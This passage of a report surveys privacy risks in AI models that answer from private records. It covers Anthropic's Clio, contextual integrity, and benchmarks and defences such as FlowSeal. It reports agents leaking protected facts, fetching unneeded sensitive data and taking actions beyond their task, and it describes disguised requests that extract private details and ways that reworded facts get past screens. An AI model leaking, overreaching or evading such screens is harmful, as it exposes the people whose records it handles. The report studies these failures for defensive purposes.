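Title 13 legally binds census staff, whereas Anthropic's promises about Clio come mainly from its own policies, although European data protection law applies to any output that isn't anonymous. Anthropic says on its help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* that testing has validated that the outputs contain no identifiable private information, which is a stronger claim than its tests support.

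Anthropic also uses Clio for safety investigations. Tamkin and colleagues explain that for these it runs the system without the minimum counts or the audit, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Anthropic found and banned a network of automated accounts producing spam this way. A company has good reasons to look for abuse, but its users can't rely on the separation between statistics and enforcement that protects people who answer a census.

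Statistical agencies also have a legal duty to publish, while an AI company can usually keep inconvenient figures to itself. Anthropic gave up some of that freedom in its agreements with the three research groups, which let it review their work for privacy, accuracy, confidential company information and details that might help people break its rules, but not block unfavourable findings. It has also published more detail about its reasoning on privacy risks than the Census Bureau has about its board's rulings.

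The Imperial College audit was an outside check, but Anthropic chose the auditors, wrote the list of risks they worked from and set the two-week limit. The auditors found no harm in the descriptions they examined, but staff had already reviewed those descriptions, so the result is weak evidence of how well the automated steps work without that review. Anthropic says it plans to keep working with outside privacy testers as it expands the programme.

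## AI assistants that answer from private records

Anthropic staff read each description of users' chats before outside partners saw it. Nobody can read every reply from an AI assistant that answers mail all day before it is sent. Such an assistant can search its user's messages, calendar and files, or a company's personnel or patient records. Each reply is a small release from these confidential records, sent to people who have no right to see most of them.

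### How a reply gives away a fact it doesn't state

Suppose the doctor in the invented village has diabetes and is going to a conference. The organiser writes to ask what she needs in her hotel room. Her AI assistant has read her pharmacy receipts, so it asks for a fridge for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast. The reply doesn't mention diabetes, but the organiser can guess. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses an example much like this one and suggests a safer reply, in which the assistant only asks whether the room has a fridge.

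The organiser may now ask whether the fridge is for insulin. If the assistant would have said "no" for a healthy guest, declining to answer may confirm that it is. In tests of AI agents that write to one another, *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) found that requests to confirm a fact were the main route to disclosure. A count can be just as revealing. If the doctor shares the booking with one colleague, and the assistant reports that one of the two guests takes insulin, the colleague knows who it is.

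These are semantic disclosures, in which a message's meaning reveals a fact about someone even though the message repeats no protected value from the records. A filter that searched the hotel request for the doctor's diagnosis would find nothing.

### Contextual integrity

Statistical agencies ask whether a reader could work out whom a released figure describes. That question doesn't help when an assistant books a room for a doctor, because the organiser already knows who the room is for. A ban on releasing identifiable facts would also prevent the booking, since the assistant has to give the doctor's name and dates.

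Research on assistants mostly uses a different standard, contextual integrity, which Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. Under this standard, a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of the setting the information came from. According to *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), five things define a flow: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the conditions for sharing it. A postal address belongs in a delivery order but not in a question about how a product works. The doctor's pharmacist needs to know about her insulin, but the conference organiser doesn't.

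The Census Bureau had a failure of this kind in 1997, when a husband learned of his wife's earlier marriage from her survey answers. He wasn't entitled to that information, although the Bureau was, so this was a failure even though nobody had re-identified anything.

Contextual integrity is a better standard for correspondence than identifiability, but it is harder to apply. An agency can check identifiability by counting the firms in a cell, whereas whether an organiser should hear about a guest's illness depends on what people expect in that setting, which varies from person to person.

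### How far people and models agree

*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) asked 599 people to judge messages that AI models had written in invented situations. Two people who judged the same message agreed 78% of the time on whether it leaked something sensitive. That is 0.56 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The researchers then had four AI models judge new messages. Agreement among the models averaged only 0.47, but it rose to 0.71 when they could read people's comments on other replies to the same request. On 60 messages that the researchers had carefully labelled themselves, the models scored 0.45 without human comments, while a majority vote of the ordinary annotators scored 0.62. The test was small, but a model without human comments seems to be a mediocre judge of what people consider a leak.

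Some studies report much higher agreement because they use an easier test. In *PrivacyBench* (2025), a model's verdict matched a person's in 93 of 100 conversations, but both counted a leak only if the reply revealed the secret fully and explicitly. The hotel request would not count as a leak under that rule. *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)* (2026) also counts inferences, and its model judges agreed with people 82% to 87% of the time on how much a message disclosed. People also found the task hard. Eight of them labelled what was certain in the same ten messages, what a reader could infer and what only a stereotype suggested. Two labellers gave identical answers to all three questions 39.5% of the time.

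Model judges also tend to err by missing sensitive information. In *CI-Work* (2026), a judge matched the majority view of three people in 88% of cases, and in 38 of the 43 mismatches it missed sensitive information that the people noticed. Leak rates based on such judges may therefore be somewhat too low.

### Leaving the decision to the assistant

A developer can put the check in three places, and each gives it different information to work with.

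| Where the check is | What it can take into account | What gets past it | Effect on finished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant's own judgement | The whole task and conversation | Hints, helpful extras, disguised requests | Small with a simple instruction, sometimes large with extra planning |
| A second model that screens outgoing messages | The message, and in some designs the private records | Reworded facts, facts spread over several messages | Severe if the screen has only the message |
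| Limits on what the assistant may fetch or pass on | The source, the owner and the recipient | Misuse of information that the task requires | Hardly measured |

The easiest check to add is an instruction telling the assistant to share only what the recipient needs. Huang and colleagues tried this with five models, using ten invented users, ten sensitive attributes such as diabetes or money trouble, and ten routine requests such as hotel bookings. A separate model, which couldn't see the user's records, read each reply and made at most three guesses about the user's private attributes. They collected five replies per case and counted a leak if any of the five gave the attribute away. They then subtracted the rate of correct guesses for users whose records didn't contain the attribute.

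With the instruction, GPT-6.1 Sol never named the attribute, but the guesser still worked it out in 25% of cases. The figure was 16% for Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. A single reply would leak less often than a set of five. The instruction barely made the replies less useful, since these three models still met all the user's stated requirements in 90% to 95% of cases. They avoided the word "diabetes" but still included the low-sugar breakfast. Deleting the name of the condition from the records hardly helped either.

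Longer office tasks give an assistant more chances to reveal too much. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 combinations of model and agent software on 936 tasks involving mail, calendars, documents and other applications. Each combination completed about 94% of the tasks or more, but each also sent protected information to someone who shouldn't have had it. This happened in 32.5% of tasks for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, the lowest rate, and in 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest. The researchers kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked information, so these rates are a poor guide to how often assistants leak in ordinary work.

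On average, the agents leaked 17% of the credit card details they were supposed to protect, 77% of the booking details and 85% of the personal preferences. They are fairly good at protecting facts that look secret in any context, but poor at withholding ordinary facts from the wrong person, which is the kind of failure contextual integrity is about.

More deliberate reasoning does better. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the model plans each task before doing it. The model notes where each piece of information came from and who would receive it, then works out what each recipient could infer from it given what they already know. If the plan reveals too much, the model revises it.

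Staab and colleagues tested six models on 986 sequences of about six tasks each. Planning raised the share of sequences with no detected leak by 22 to 55 percentage points, to between 59% and 82%. A simple privacy instruction, tried on three of the models, changed the share of leak-free tasks by at most 3.2 points, and lowered it for one model. With planning, Gemini 3.8 Flash's average score for getting the work done fell only from 0.97 to 0.94, though each sequence took about four times as long. DeepSeek V3.2's score fell from 0.90 to 0.72.

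Leaks also add up over a sequence of tasks, so a failure rate that looks tolerable for one message is much less tolerable for a week's correspondence. Without planning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked nothing in 88% of tasks, but it got through only 52% of sequences without a leak.

### Screening each message

Another weakness of an assistant's own judgement is that the outsider it is writing to can influence it. People can disguise a request for private facts as ordinary shared work, and an assistant that doesn't recognise the request won't apply its rules. A separate screen avoids this if it never reads the outsider's side of the conversation.

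Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, built a system called FlowSeal that combines a screen with information-flow limits, which are rules about where data may go that depend on where it came from. It works like this:

1. Each private record has a label that gives its owner and the people who may receive it.
2. Once the assistant has read a record, anything it writes from that record inherits the label. A summary of two records needs permission for both.
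3. Ordinary software, which the assistant can't bypass, intercepts every outgoing message. It lets messages through to approved recipients and blocks those to banned ones.
4. For anyone else, a separate model compares the draft with the private records and answers SAFE or BLOCKED. SAFE means that nothing in the draft derives from the records, so the software lifts the restriction. This is the declassification step.
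5. If the answer is BLOCKED, the assistant can rewrite the message or ask the records' owner for permission.

The screening model gives no reasons, because an explanation could reveal what is in the records. In the hotel example, it would be given the pharmacy receipts along with the draft and should connect the fridge with the insulin. A filter given only the draft would be checking a harmless-looking request for a fridge.

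Access to the records greatly affects how much work gets done. Shim and colleagues gave the assistant 105 ordinary requests that called for no private information and ran each three times. With FlowSeal, it answered satisfactorily 72.4% of the time. With a filter that examined only outgoing text, the rate was 25.1% because the filter blocked so much. One set of written instructions did slightly better than FlowSeal, at 75.9%, but protected the records far less well.

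The researchers also tried three kinds of disguised request. An assistant with elaborate written instructions revealed between 44% and 76% of the protected items, compared with between 0.5% and 2.3% for one with FlowSeal. The assistants ran on older models, mainly DeepSeek V3.2, so the gap may be smaller with current ones.

Removing FlowSeal's interceptor raised the share of items leaked from 0.5% to 28.4% for one kind of disguised request. Making the screen approve everything instead raised it to 24.9%. When the screen blocked every message to people not yet approved, only 1.3% leaked, but the assistant finished no ordinary tasks. Labels alone are too blunt because they show that the assistant has read the doctor's medical records, but not whether its note about parking contains anything from them.

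Shim and colleagues prove that no labelled record can reach an unauthorised recipient unless the screen makes a mistake. This guarantee is much weaker than differential privacy's because it depends on a language model being right each time. The screen's main mistake is missing facts that the assistant has reworded, but it also blocks some harmless messages that mention a record by name. A fact could also leak in pieces through several messages that each look safe, much as differencing exposes someone by comparing two tables that are each safe alone.

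The figure of 72.4% also makes the system look more practical than it is. In another test, the requests were legitimate and the records' owner would agree to share if asked. FlowSeal's assistant passed on only 32.7% of the items, compared with 61% to 86% under four other defences, mainly because it was less likely to ask the owner. A clinic that routinely refers patients to specialists could not use a system that failed to pass on two-thirds of the information it should share.

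### Limiting what the assistant can fetch

An assistant can't pass on a record it has never read, so *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) measures what agents acquire as well as what they say. The researchers invented 1,182 cases in 16 fields, including healthcare, finance and law, and decided beforehand what information each task required. In one case, the task needs two laboratory results, and the agent can request just those two fields or the patient's whole record, which includes a national identity number and home address.

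The ten agents fetched sensitive information they didn't need in 7% to 52% of cases. Agents that completed more tasks tended to do so more often. The smallest Llama model had the lowest rate but completed only 54% of its tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest rate and completed 86%. But GPT-5.1 also completed 86% and fetched unneeded sensitive information in only 21% of cases.

After each task, the researchers asked the agent a follow-up question about the sensitive information, and it disclosed some in 17% to 58% of cases. Depending on the agent, only 1% to 7% of all cases ended with the agent holding unneeded information and disclosing none of it in either answer. This was a stress test, and real correspondents may seldom ask such questions, but a reviewer who read only the first answer could have missed the risk.

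An instruction not to overreach reduced unnecessary fetching from 48% to 36% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 21% to 12% for GPT-5.1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that software should enforce the limits, for example by returning only named fields or opening only certain files. They want the person responsible for the work to choose these limits with a privacy or subject expert, rather than leave the choice to the agent. Secure research environments similarly remove unnecessary details from records before a researcher arrives.

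Every case in the test could be completed with the minimum information, so a well-chosen limit on information need not prevent any task from being finished. But in open-ended work, nobody can list in advance everything an assistant will need. If the limit is too tight, the assistant can't finish the work, but a limit that allows for every possible need protects little.

Limits can also apply to what the assistant passes on. *MNC* (2026) gives the example of arranging a meeting, where the coordinator needs one time that suits everybody but not the reasons people are busy. Software could let each person's assistant send only free times. Without such a rule, an assistant arranging a meeting for the doctor may say that she will be at the diabetes clinic on Tuesday. A limit on fetching can't prevent this, because the assistant has to read her diary to arrange the meeting.

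### What a person can approve

FlowSeal and the planning system both refer some decisions to a person, and how many depends heavily on the model. Staab and colleagues found that Gemini 3.8 Flash consulted the user on 3% of tasks and GPT-5.4 on 89%. An assistant with 200 tasks a day would therefore ask 6 questions or nearly 180. At three minutes each, the lowest estimate for the British output checkers, answering them would take about 18 minutes or nearly nine hours.

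Counting every message the user approved as proper raises GPT-5.4's share of sequences that were both useful and free of leaks from 70% to 98%. But another AI model played the user and accepted nearly everything, so the increase shows how approval affects the score, not whether a real person would notice a leak.

Most of the evidence on real people comes from coding agents, which ask permission to run commands rather than to send messages. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" to mean that people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's requests. That rate alone is weak evidence that users aren't paying attention, because most commands are harmless.

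The website Hyrax reports a better test, in which people stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%) and an AI classifier stopped 937 (89%). People caught about 17% early in a session but only 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was using these figures to justify replacing manual approval with its classifier, so it had an interest in the result. Other studies have similar findings, however. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time.

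Letting people choose when an agent should ask for permission doesn't stop it from overreaching. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which users wrote these rules themselves. Agents working under the rules took 148 actions that went beyond their task, and the users had approved 133 of them.

Messages may be harder to judge than commands. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action may not contain the information a person needs to judge it. The doctor could easily approve the hotel request, because nothing in it looks private. She would need the assistant to tell her that the organiser might guess she has diabetes, and Huang and colleagues recommend this kind of warning. People do seem to read some requests properly. Hyrax reports that users of Anthropic's coding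 agent reject 39% of its plans, although they may often do so because they dislike the plan, not because it is dangerous.

It therefore makes sense to ask people rarely, and only when they have a real decision to make. As in output checking, software can handle the routine cases, sending messages without asking if they draw on no private records or if the recipient already has permission. For the rest, Staab and colleagues have the assistant try leaving the private detail out, then making it vaguer, then masking it, before it asks. A person then decides only on messages where the task requires a private fact and the recipient is new.

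The person who approves such a message should be the one whose information it contains. The doctor can decide who hears about her own diabetes, but she can't consent on behalf of a patient whose file her assistant has read. An organisation could test whoever approves messages by occasionally planting a leak, as it could with output checkers.
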